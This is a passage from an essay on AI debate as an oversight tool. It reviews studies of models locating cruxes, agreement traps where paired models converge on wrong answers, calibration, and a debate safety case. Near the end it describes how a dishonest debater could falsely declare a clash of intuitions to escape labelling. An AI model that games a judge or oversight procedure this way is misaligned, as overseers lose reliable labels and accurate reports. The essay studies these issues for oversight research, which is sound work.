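In one transcript, Claude and GPT-4o had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick the right intermediate result from a list. Claude chose 3/7, because $(3 + 3/7) \times 7 = 24$. GPT-4o chose 6, although its calculation, $3 \times 7 + 3$, left out one of the sevens and never produced a 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, then swapped back in the second turn. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 and Claude kept that answer, so they agreed on the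 right one.

In that last turn, Claude finally pointed out that GPT-4o had used only three of the four numbers. This was the real crux, but the models write their messages at the same time, so GPT-4o had switched before it could read Claude's message.

### Agreement traps

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases in which both models settle on the same wrong answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The published accuracies imply that more than a third of these agreements were traps, and the judge rejected almost none of them.

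The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude was right on 63.6% of the disputed questions before the discussion, but the judges were right on 38% of them afterward. So the judges would have done much better if Claude had never read GPT-4o's reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer. From those figures one can work out how easily each model gave way:

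| Model | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its switches revealed little about which answer was correct. A model that switches this readily also gives an overseer little information about cruxes. Even if it cites a particular conflict as its reason, it would probably have switched whatever the other model had written. Kimi was better at telling when to switch.

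Changing one model's instructions didn't seem to make the judge more accurate. On GPQA, the judge's accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% whether the researchers told that model to seek agreement or to resist it.

Jiang and colleagues think the answer lies in calibration, meaning that a model should be confident only when it is likely to be right. They turned high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and measured the average squared error, which was around 0.1 when a model kept or adopted the right answer and around 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. They describe the models as well calibrated in the first case and far worse in the second. But a model that always reported high confidence would have an error of $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$ when right and $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ when wrong. The measured errors are close to these, so the models probably just reported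 high confidence most of the time.

The theorem supporting the procedure needs much better calibration than this. If $\beta$ is the larger of the two models' average squared errors, the theorem guarantees that they will agree on the right answer with probability at least $1 - 8\beta$. This is only 20% when $\beta = 0.1$, and the theorem guarantees nothing once $\beta$ reaches 0.125.

The gain over debate disappeared with stronger judges. Let $T$ be the share of cases in which the models agree on the right answer, $D$ the share in which they still disagree at the end, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the right one of two answers. If the judge accepts every agreement, its accuracy is

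$$T + qD.$$

Debaters can't agree, so in a debate $T = 0$, $D = 1$ and the accuracy is $q$. A better judge has a higher $q$, which helps a lot in debate but makes almost no difference to the collaborative procedure, where $D$ was about 0.02. Debate therefore becomes more accurate than the collaborative procedure once the judge picks the right debater more often than the models' agreements are correct.

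Jiang and colleagues saw this when they added GPT-4 as a third judge for GPT-4o and Claude. On average, the procedure beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. They left out the second pair because its judges were too similar in ability. The result therefore comes from one pair of models, and even the strongest judge was a model from 2023.

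### Twelve unsettled disagreements

Jiang and colleagues describe two good outcomes for their procedure: the models agree, or they isolate the crux that still divides them. The second is the one that matters for a clash of intuitions, and it almost never happened. Only 12 of the 619 runs they tabulate ended in disagreement, two between GPT-4o and Claude and ten between GLM and Kimi. In all 12, the judge chose one of the models' two answers. The researchers don't say how often it chose the right one, and 12 cases would be too few to show whether the crux had helped.

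Every question also had a known answer, so in every disagreement at least one model had made a mistake that the other could point out. If two models took over Alice and Bob's dispute about the care home's robot, neither would have a mistake to admit, but the one speaking for Bob might still adopt Alice's answer after a turn or two, as GPT-4o nearly always did. The overseer would then read that the models agreed, with no answer key to show that anything had gone wrong, and would never learn that they had disagreed about whether it is bad to be happily mistaken.

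Jiang and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would cause similar problems for debate and for their procedure. They also did no training, so their experiments don't show what the models would learn to do if they were rewarded for reaching agreement.

### Whether a model knows what its answer depends on

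An overseer who asks a debater for its crux assumes that the debater knows what it is. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on forecasts. When a model answers the same question several times, its reasoning differs from run to run. Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which the runs disagree and whose answer may have changed the conclusion.

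By this definition, finding a crux requires comparing multiple runs. In one example, a model forecasts whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If the model assesses the airline's cash the same way in every run, cash isn't a crux, however much it matters to the forecast. The importance of a rival airline's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the model judges it differently from run to run.

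The study used two sets of forecasts, all made before the events in February and March 2026. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that was new at the time, made nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, using a fixed set of scouting reports. The older GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, searching the web separately for each forecast.

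The researchers then collected two lists of cruxes for each event. For the first, a model that had seen none of the forecasts predicted where they would disagree. For the second, a model compared the finished forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed. Reber and colleagues drew 25 cruxes from each list, and another model helped group those that the same answer would settle. If the predictions were good, many groups should contain cruxes from both lists.

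To see how many to expect, they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "observed" at random among the same 50 cruxes and counted again.

| Source of the first list | Events | Groups with both kinds | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Predictions in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| One finished forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| One finished forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

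The predictions matched less often than the shuffled labels in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. Reading one finished forecast gave closer matches, but for basketball this method still missed more than two thirds of the observed cruxes.

Shuffling mixes the two existing lists, so it shows how much they would overlap if both had come from the same source. It doesn't show how well random guesses would have predicted the cruxes. For example, a group of two cruxes has a 51% chance of containing one of each kind after shuffling. The real lists overlapped much less because they were about different things. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model predicted a disagreement about whether free throws would decide the game. One actual disagreement between the forecasts was over how many turnovers Iowa State had forced against an earlier opponent.

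Some of the mismatch came from vagueness. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the real and shuffled figures for basketball fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%. Results for three other families of models were in the same direction, and models were at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts.

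The finding may apply more to small cruxes than to important ones. Some forecasts may have differed on recorded facts, such as how many possessions a past opponent lost, only because one scouting report mentioned them and another didn't. Reber and colleagues counted all cruxes equally and did not test whether a different answer would have changed any forecast. Two forecasts could differ on a crux and still predict the same winner. The researchers also chose their method of matching cruxes by how well it agreed with a language model's judgement, not people's.

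Even so, it would be safer for an overseer to run the debate several times and see which claims keep dividing the two sides than to ask one copy of a debater for its crux. For the basketball games, each extra forecast added about three new cruxes, and the list was still growing after nine forecasts, so a few repetitions may not find them all.

Comparing runs of a single model could also miss a clash of intuitions. If the belief that it is bad to be happily mistaken is present in every run, it will never appear on the list, even though the model's whole answer may depend on it. It would appear only if the overseer compared runs in which the model argued for Alice with runs in which it argued for Bob.

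### Cruxes that move a market

Reber and colleagues could not say how much the cruxes mattered. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative each model's cruxes were on average, for questions about current events. The team, some of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, used the same idea of the value of information, but took the changes of opinion from a betting market instead of asking people to imagine them.

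They chose 293 questions from Polymarket, where the price of a bet shows roughly how likely people think an event is. Each AI model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should be settled within a particular 30-day period. Another model later worked out the answer and when it had become known. If the average price was $p$ in the 24 hours before that moment and $p'$ in the 24 hours after, the score in bits was

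$$p' \log_2 \frac{p'}{p} + (1-p') \log_2 \frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

Only one answer to a crux comes true, so nobody can observe how the price would have changed under the other. But the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely each answer was, equals the value of information. In the institute's example, the concerned participant's crux had a value of information of 0.042 bits. The change in her forecast would score 0.178 bits under the first answer, which she thought 20% likely, and 0.008 bits under the second, so the weighted average is $0.2 \times 0.178 + 0.8 \times 0.008 = 0.042$. A single score therefore gives little information about one crux, but the average over many cruxes is a fair estimate of how good a model is at finding them.

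The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a question moving from 50% to about 57%. Picking a random moment in the period, with no crux, averaged 0.007 bits (50% to about 55%), because prices move anyway. Picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits (50% to about 71%).

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models, from DeepSeek-V3.1 down to GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not. The top three models all came out in early 2026. Across the eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, so newer models may well do better.

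Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, along with the answer to each crux, and the models' average squared error in forecasting fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Real forecasters wouldn't know those answers in advance, but the test shows that the cruxes had some bearing on the questions.

Small differences in wording could greatly affect a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek's required them to arrest and charge one. When the police arrested two suspects, the market moved and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the price had already adjusted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. The two cruxes would have been about equally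 useful for understanding why people disagreed about the jewels, so the score partly reflects which crux is resolved first.

This method can't measure a moral crux, because no event will settle whether it is bad to be happily mistaken. To discourage vague questions, Dai and colleagues gave a score of zero to every crux that could not be settled. This rule is reasonable for forecasting, but it would give the real crux of Alice and Bob's dispute the lowest possible score.

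### Mapping arguments that people have already had

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used models to compare people's arguments and did find some disagreements about values. The study examined 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, in which scientists, executives and others discuss AI at length. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, combined the results. The study sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and evaluations of what is good or desirable.

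The models then compared optimists with pessimists on three topics and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. This is similar to looking for the point where a debate ends, except that most of the people had never argued with each other.

About 40% of the roots of disagreement over whether AI threatens humanity's existence were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were evaluations. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. In disagreements about jobs, nearly half of the roots were forecasts and only 7% were evaluations.

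On AI companionship, by contrast, evaluations made up a third of the divergences and about a quarter of the premises. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on the topic. For example, one guest, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Another, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, didn't dispute her measurements but held that contact with real people is preferable. All the roots the models found between the two were evaluations. Alice and Bob similarly agree that the robot calms the resident but disagree about whether that kind of comfort is good for her.

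Guests often left their evaluations and definitions unspoken. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluations and 39.7% of the definitions, but only about 9% of the facts. An overseer who reads only what debaters write down may therefore find the factual disputes and miss the others. Models can also infer a value that the speaker doesn't hold, and nobody asked the guests whether they held the values attributed to them.

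Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the models reported the arguments accurately, but weaker evidence that they found the right root disagreements, because the models themselves judged whether resolving one disagreement would make another disappear. Koçak and colleagues also point out that people might clear up some divergences, and discover others, if they spoke to each other.

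Koçak and colleagues argue that mapping a disagreement helps the public and policymakers even when the opponents never agree. They note that their results match the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they differ on forecasts and causes. Unlike the institute, they did not need participants' time. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a similar tool, which sorts disagreements into conflicts of values, definitions, assumptions and priorities, and traces where two perspectives begin to diverge. The case for these maps is plausible, but Koçak and colleagues did not test whether anyone makes better decisions with one.

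### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether AI models can correctly locate a clash of intuitions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) calls the lack of ground truth the main obstacle to improving models' reasoning about conceptual questions. It proposes rating arguments instead of conclusions, partly by how central each argument is to the issue, since both sides of a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments are important.

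Two studies of debate address related subjects. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used moral dilemmas but measured who won. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet discuss everyday dilemmas and classified the values that came up, but a value can come up often without being the reason two people disagree.

There is a way to check the location without knowing the answer to the moral question. Nobody can look up whether the care home should let the resident keep the robot, but researchers can find out what Alice and Bob would say about a slightly different case. An experiment could run as follows:

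1. Researchers recruit people who disagree about a case like this one and accept the same facts. They keep only those who give the same answer a month later.
2. Two models read the reasons on each side and look for the crux. Some pairs use recursive narrowing, and others use the procedure of Jiang and colleagues. As a control, a single model names a likely crux without any debate.
3. Outsiders who have never met the recruits read about the original case and each recruit's answer to it. Some also read one of the cruxes, some read a judge's verdict, and some read nothing more.
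4. The outsiders predict how each recruit will judge a set of new cases, such as one where the resident knows that the robot is a machine. The recruits then judge those cases themselves.

If the models have found the real crux, outsiders who read it should make better predictions about the recruits. Suppose they are right 60% of the time without it and 70% with it. Researchers would need about 360 predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. In practice they would need more, because predictions about the same recruit are not independent.

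People have to judge the new cases, because models may be poor substitutes. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models propose definitions of 20 concepts, offer counterexamples and revise the definitions. A model acting as judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as people did. Philosophers use counterexamples to find out what an intuition responds to, so relying on a model that accepts too many might lead researchers to find a disagreement that no two people have.

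The recruits could also help researchers detect agreement traps. If the model speaking for Bob concedes, researchers can show its reasons to the recruits who share Bob's view and ask whether they would concede too. If most wouldn't, the models have agreed about something that still divides the people they represented.

The control matters most for deciding whether narrowing is worthwhile. Reber and colleagues found that cruxes named in advance poorly predicted where forecasts would differ, but cruxes may be easier to predict in moral disputes, because philosophers have written about many of them and models have been trained on that writing. A single model might guess immediately that Alice and Bob disagree about happy mistakes. If such guesses helped outsiders as much as the results of a full debate, an overseer could skip the debate.

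## What an overseer can do with a located but unsettled disagreement

Finding the crux of a disagreement is useful only if it changes what the overseer does next. An overseer can look for a missing fact, but a clash of intuitions may stay unresolved for years, and the overseer usually has to decide sooner.

Take the clinic whose AI assistant could send a patient a true but frightening message about strokes. Alice and Bob agree that the message would benefit her and that she would approve of it afterwards. Alice thinks this approval is enough to make the message legitimate. Bob thinks the route matters too, and that the clinic would wrong her by working on her fear. Once the clinic knows this, it can do at least six things, several of them at once:

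| Use | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|
| Choose an action that both sides accept | Ask the patient beforehand whether she wants a frightening message |
| Give a conditional answer | Tell staff what to send on each of the two views |
| Direct further inquiry | Stop studying whether the message works, and study how to ask her |
| Refer the intuition to people entitled to decide it | Put the question to the patient, or to an ethics committee |
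| Hedge | Send another plain reminder, which is nobody's favourite but wrongs no one |
| Withhold a training label | Leave the verdict out of the assistant's training |

### Three actions and two views

Suppose that the possible actions have the following invented values. Each column assumes that one of the two views is correct.

| Action | Approval is enough | The route matters |
|---|---|---|
| Send the frightening message | 10 | −20 |
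| Send another plain reminder | 4 | 4 |
| Ask the patient beforehand | 8 | 7 |

The frightening message is the most likely to get the patient back on her tablets, so it scores highest if sending it doesn't wrong her. If it does wrong her, it scores very badly. A plain reminder wrongs nobody, but she has already ignored one. A third option is for a nurse to ask her first, explaining that plain reminders don't seem to work and offering her a message meant to frighten her. She might refuse, so on Alice's view asking scores a little lower than sending the message without asking. On Bob's view asking loses another point, because the conversation may put some pressure on her.

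The overseer has to choose without knowing which view is right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes the most influential rule for such cases, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The overseer multiplies an action's value on each view by their credence in that view, meaning how confident they are in it, and adds the results. If $p$ is the credence that approval is enough, the three actions are worth

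$$\text{frighten: } 30p - 20, \qquad \text{remind: } 4, \qquad \text{ask: } 7 + p.$$

At first the clinic may consider only the two messages. At even credence, the frightening one is worth −5, so the clinic should send the plain reminder, worth 4. If someone could settle the intuition first, the clinic would send the frightening message in one case and the plain reminder in the other, for an average of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$. Settling it would therefore be worth $7 - 4 = 3$. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

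Nobody can settle the disagreement, but knowing its crux suggests the third action, asking the patient in advance whether she agrees to be frightened. Bob objects to moving her by fear when someone could have reasoned with her. If she agrees in advance, she has already weighed the reason for the fear. Alice cares about the patient's approval, which the clinic would get sooner by asking. At even credence in the two views, asking has an expected value of 7.5, which is more than the clinic could expect if it knew which view was right but could choose only between the two messages. The frightening message has a higher expected value than asking only when $30p - 20 > 7 + p$, that is, when the credence $p$ in Alice's view is above about 93%.

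Asking also makes it less important to settle the intuition. With all three actions available, settling it would raise the expected value from 7.5 to $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$, a gain of only 1.

If the patient can't be reached for a conversation, the third action isn't available, and the clinic gains nothing by locating the disagreement because it would send the plain reminder with or without the debate. The gain also shrinks if the clinic might have thought of asking anyway, as many nurses would. If there was an even chance of that, the debate's expected contribution falls from 3.5 to 1.75, before subtracting the debate's cost.

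The matched cases that debaters use to find a crux are a good place to look for new actions when none come to mind. In the care home dispute, Alice and Bob both accepted the case in which the robot calms the resident and she knows that it is a machine. The home could try to create that case by gently telling her what the robot is, then seeing whether she still wants it. But she may forget each time, which would leave the home with its original two options.

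### Comparing values across the views

The calculation treats one unit of value on Alice's view as equal to one unit on Bob's, and it is hard to say what would make that true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the right way to decide depends on how much structure the views have. Some views only rank the actions, while others also specify how much better one action is than another, and some of those can be compared with rival views on a common scale.

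In the example, asking scores higher than the plain reminder on both views, so an overseer can prefer it without assigning credences to the views or converting between their scales. Choosing between asking and the frightening message is harder, because the message scores 2 higher on Alice's view and asking scores 27 higher on Bob's. If the overseer gives the two views equal credence, the message is the better choice only if a unit on Bob's scale is worth less than about a thirteenth of a unit on Alice's.

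An overseer who distrusts the shared scale could stretch each column so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. An overseer who trusts only the rankings could give two points to each view's favourite action, one to the next and none to the last. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Best action at even credence | Credence in Alice's view at which the frightening message overtakes asking |
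|---|---|---|
| Use the values as they stand | Ask | 93% |
| Stretch each column from 0 to 1 | Ask | 75% |
| Use only the rankings | Ask | 67% |

Asking is the best option under every method at even credence, but the point at which the overseer should switch varies a lot. The choice between the two messages depends more on the method. If those are the only options, both of the other methods rate them equally at even credence, so the plain reminder came out ahead earlier only because a unit was worth the same in both columns.

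Some philosophers conclude that hedging between moral views makes no sense, because theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism offer reasons that nobody can compare. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney responds by looking for groups of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison, rather than for a scale that covers all theories at once.

This approach is promising for Alice and Bob because their debate has established that they both want the patient to stay on her tablets and agree how likely each message is to achieve that. The overseer can therefore measure the disputed wrong in shared units by asking Bob how many extra months on the tablets would make up for it. Narrowing the disagreement helps here even without settling it, unless Bob answers that no number of months would be enough, in which case −20 misrepresents his view.

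A very large number would cause a different problem. Suppose Bob insists that the wrong is worth −20,000. The overseer should then avoid the frightening message even if they are 99% confident that Bob is mistaken, because its expected value is about −190. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* criticises the usual rule for letting extreme views dominate, and proposes rules based on methods for combining the welfare of different members of a society. A debater who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate the stakes, so an overseer should check the debaters' numbers against cases before using them.

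The credences are no easier to justify. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli discusses whether people can sensibly assign intermediate probabilities to moral claims at all. He also considers uncertainty about how to act when one is morally uncertain. An overseer who isn't sure which of the three methods is correct faces this second problem. Asking the patient is attractive partly because all three methods recommend it.

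The facts may also be less certain than the debaters assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that many debates in ethics rely on idealised cases in which people know exactly what their actions will cause. Alice and Bob likewise took the patient's later approval for granted. Suppose the clinic is only 90% sure the patient will approve, and that on Alice's view the message would be worth −20 without that approval. The message is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ even if Alice is right. Asking is worth 8, so it is the best action on both views, and their disagreement no longer affects the decision.

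### Conditional answers, inquiry and referral

The clinic could publish a conditional answer instead of choosing one action for everybody. The answer would say that if later approval is enough, the clinic should send the frightening message, and if the route matters, it should ask first. A second clinic whose staff are all convinced by Bob could use the same answer without holding a new debate. Conditional answers like this resemble the if-then statements that people reach through double crux. They depend on the claims both sides accept, so if Alice and Bob are both wrong about whether fear keeps the patient on her tablets, the clinic's answer is wrong too.

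Such an answer leaves the moral choice to its reader, which helps when the reader has a view and the right to act on it. It is less useful to an assistant that has to send something by a deadline. A clinic that can't ask in time can hedge. At 70% credence in Alice's view, the frightening message has an expected value of 1 and the plain reminder 4, so the clinic should send the reminder, even though it thinks Alice is probably right and she would send the frightening message.

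Knowing the crux also helps the overseer decide what to investigate. The clinic might have planned a study to see whether frightening messages work even better than it thought. But if the clinic can ask patients and gives the two views equal credence, the message's value on Alice's view would have to rise from 10 to more than 35 before the clinic preferred sending it, so that study is almost certainly a waste of money. A study of how patients react to being asked would be more valuable, because the clinic's choice now depends on their reaction.

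The third possibility is to refer the question to someone who can decide it. The patient can decide how her own clinic may talk to her without a general theory of legitimate influence. In other cases, no one person can decide. No one can consent for the pigs in a medical experiment, for example, so a committee or a legislature would have to decide, and the people who lose the vote would still have to live with the result.

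Carlsmith thinks AI systems that are unsure about a philosophical question may often be able to "just ask us". He says this can fail if people can't understand the situation, if there is no time, or if explaining the situation influences their answer. Narrowing the disagreement helps people understand it, since "may we frighten you?" is easier to understand than a long transcript. But it doesn't help when there is no time, and it may increase the explanation's influence on their answer.

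He also leaves open whose philosophy an AI system should follow, and compares this with the question of whom it should be aligned to. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought people currently have to choose between imposing their own philosophical tradition on everyone else and having AI systems somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions. He found neither option acceptable. Locating the disagreement narrows this choice, because the clinic still has to choose who settles one claim but doesn't have to decide who is right about ethics.

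### Agreement on the repugnant conclusion

In at least one well-known dispute, people with different intuitions have agreed on what to do next. The dispute is about what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

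The conclusion follows from adding up welfare. Ten billion lives worth 100 units each total a trillion units, and so do 100 trillion lives worth 0.01 units each. With one more such life, the larger population has the higher total and so counts as better. Many people find this obviously false, and for much of the history of population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, philosophers have looked for theories that avoid it.

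Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, issued a joint statement with 29 signatories, mostly philosophers and economists. They agree on three claims:

1. A theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
2. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
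3. Other properties of a theory matter as well, and may prove decisive.

They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion. They also take no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid it, on any population policy, or on whether the conclusion is well defined.

The signatories reach these claims in different ways. Each accepts at least one of the following arguments, and some reject others.

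Some signatories distrust the intuition because people can't picture enormous numbers and may fail to notice how small amounts add up. People may also imagine themselves among the happy ten billion, or picture a life barely worth living as bad, when by definition it is slightly good.

A second argument starts from proofs that several attractive principles can't all be true unless the repugnant conclusion is also true. One can read these proofs as arguments for the conclusion, though philosophers have often treated them as a puzzle. Others say the conclusion makes sense only if people can identify a life worth living before comparing populations, and they doubt that people can. Another argument is for those who think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If the larger population consists of different people, and these are the best lives they could have had, nobody in it has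 a complaint.

The remaining argument is the most useful for an overseer. A population as large as the conclusion requires may never be possible, so in every decision people will actually face, theories that imply the conclusion may give the same advice as theories that avoid it. If so, a government could choose a population policy without settling whether the intuition is right, just as the clinic can ask its patient.

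Someone who thinks the conclusion is true and someone who thinks it is meaningless can both accept that researchers shouldn't reject a theory merely for implying it. They only need to agree on what the intuition may be used for, even if they don't share it.

The statement is weaker evidence about how opponents would behave, because nobody had to sign it. When Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who agreed with every claim still thought it shouldn't have been published, and asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people weren't ready to say the opposite. Another reader found little argument in it and a hint of an appeal to authority. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position, and that joint papers are common in fields that advise on policy, such as climate research.

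The critics are right that a list of names is little evidence of whether the claims are true. The list would have been more impressive if it had included people who think every adequate theory must avoid the conclusion, but they could not have signed the first claim, however it was worded, because they treat the intuition as decisive. In the clinic's case, Bob accepts asking only because his objection was to the route. If he had objected to frightening patients under any circumstances, no action would have been acceptable to both sides.

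### Objections to the value of location

The debate has replaced the clinic's question about a message with one about approval. If the clinic has only the two messages, it can't answer either question, so the debate has only moved the problem. In other cases the new question is easier to handle, because somebody is entitled to decide it or because the clinic can avoid it.

The same disagreement may also come up repeatedly. Suppose the clinic has 200 such patients, and 60% of its judges share Alice's intuition. If it holds a separate debate about each patient before a randomly chosen judge, about 120 patients will get the frightening message and 80 won't, only because of which judge they were assigned. A single decision about the crux would treat all the patients alike, but a mistaken one would wrong all 200, which is a reason to hedge.

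A more serious worry is that people may judge a bare claim less well than a whole case. A judge may agree that later approval makes a truthful and beneficial influence legitimate, "whatever route it works by", because the claim sounds tolerant. But the same judge might refuse to let the clinic play a patient an inaudible sound that makes her anxious. Philosophers often revise a principle when they see what it implies. Zuber and colleagues mention the view that practical cases may deserve more weight in this process than principles about situations that can't arise.

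The overseer can check for this by asking the judge about both the bare claim and the whole case. Given what Alice and Bob agree on, the message is legitimate if approval is enough and illegitimate if the route matters. A judge who is 80% confident that approval is enough should therefore be about 80% confident that the message is legitimate. If the judge answers 30% after reading the whole case, either narrowing the debate left out something the judge cares about, or the judge hasn't thought through one of the answers. The overseer shouldn't assume that the answer about the bare claim is the better one, and should send the debaters back to find out why the two answers conflict.

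Naming one crux can also make a disagreement look simpler than it is. Someone who reads only that "they disagree about approval" won't learn about the two objections that nobody examined, or that another pair of debaters might have ended at a different crux. Focusing on one point can affect a whole field, as in population ethics. Zuber and colleagues credit the repugnant conclusion with inspiring the field's early research, but they think it now receives too much attention and warn against letting the subject be governed by "undue attention to one consideration".

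An overseer can reduce this risk by reporting how much the verdict changes when judges suppose the crux is true or false, how often repeated debates reached it, and which objections remain open. If four debates in ten ended at the same claim, the report should call that claim a leading candidate for the crux. These details make the report less satisfying to read, and busy readers may still remember only the single claim.

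Finally, the answer may depend on how the crux is worded. The clinic could ask its ethics committee whether it may "use a patient's fear without her knowledge" or whether it may "tell a patient frankly what a stroke does", and both questions would describe the same message. Carlsmith's worry about explanations that influence people's answers applies here too.

Each debater could write their own version of the question, and the overseer could show each version to different people. If 70% accept the message under Alice's wording and 35% under Bob's, the overseer shouldn't report the average of about 52% as public opinion, because people without a stable view of the question can't settle it for others. If both versions get roughly the same answer, the overseer has better evidence, although two debaters built from the same model may share a slant that neither notices.

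Asking the patient, the clinic's preferred action, has the same weakness, because the nurse's wording might itself frighten her into agreeing. Suppose that on Bob's view this would be as bad as sending the message without asking. Then, on his view, asking is worse than the plain reminder if the chance of frightening her into agreeing is more than one in nine. With equal credence in the two views, asking remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 26%. The clinic should therefore test the conversation before relying on it, perhaps by having someone outside the clinic ask patients afterwards whether they felt free to refuse.

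### Withholding the label

When an overseer uses debates to train a model, each verdict also affects how the model answers later questions. Elasky and colleagues study debate as a way to label answers, so that the judge's verdict can serve as a reward. If a debate ends in a clash of intuitions, the label records the judge's intuition.

Training can then make a model give a uniform answer even when judges are divided. If 60% of judges think approval is enough, a model that always calls the frightening message legitimate will agree with the judge 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the judges do will agree only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Training for reward favours the first model, so its answers no longer reflect the intuition of the other 40%.

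The overseer can withhold the label when a debate ends in a clash of intuitions. Researchers don't usually allow for this. Jiang and colleagues, for example, told their judge to pick one answer even when the two models still disagreed. But if the overseer withholds labels, a liar who expects to lose would do better to claim that the dispute is a matter of intuition, so that the debate doesn't count. The overseer therefore can't rely on the debaters to declare a clash, and has to test for one with fresh judges, reworded claims and matched cases.

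Withholding also leaves the model untrained on questions that users will ask anyway, so it will answer them by generalising from its other training. A better target may be the conditional answer, because judges with opposite intuitions can agree that it is correct. Alice and Bob could both reward the model for saying that the message is legitimate if approval is enough, but not if the route matters. They would also have to penalise conditional answers to questions that have a single correct answer, or the model would learn to avoid commitment.

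### What the debate safety case requires of judges

The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch shows how much can depend on these labels. Buhl and colleagues want to argue that an AI research assistant is honest, which they define as giving correct answers. People can't check most of those answers directly, so the argument relies on a hypothetical procedure, $M$, that would write out every argument and counterargument about a question and have simulated human judges assess every final claim. $M$ is impractical to run, so the developer instead has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$ and that $M$'s answers are mostly true.

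For $M$ to be right, the judges' answers have to be good enough. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, so the developer needs to limit the systematic ones, and has to defend two claims:

1. Human judgement has limited systematic error, compared with reality.
2. The simulated judges have limited systematic error, compared with human judgement.

Contested intuitions could meet the second requirement, since a simulation might predict very accurately that six people in ten will side with Alice. The simulation would still need testing, because it might match people's first reactions but not what they think after hearing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people and models can respond differently to the same debate.

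The first requirement is the obstacle, because human judgement has no error to measure if there is no correct answer about whether approval is enough. If there is a correct answer, at least one large group of judges is wrong, and nobody can say which.

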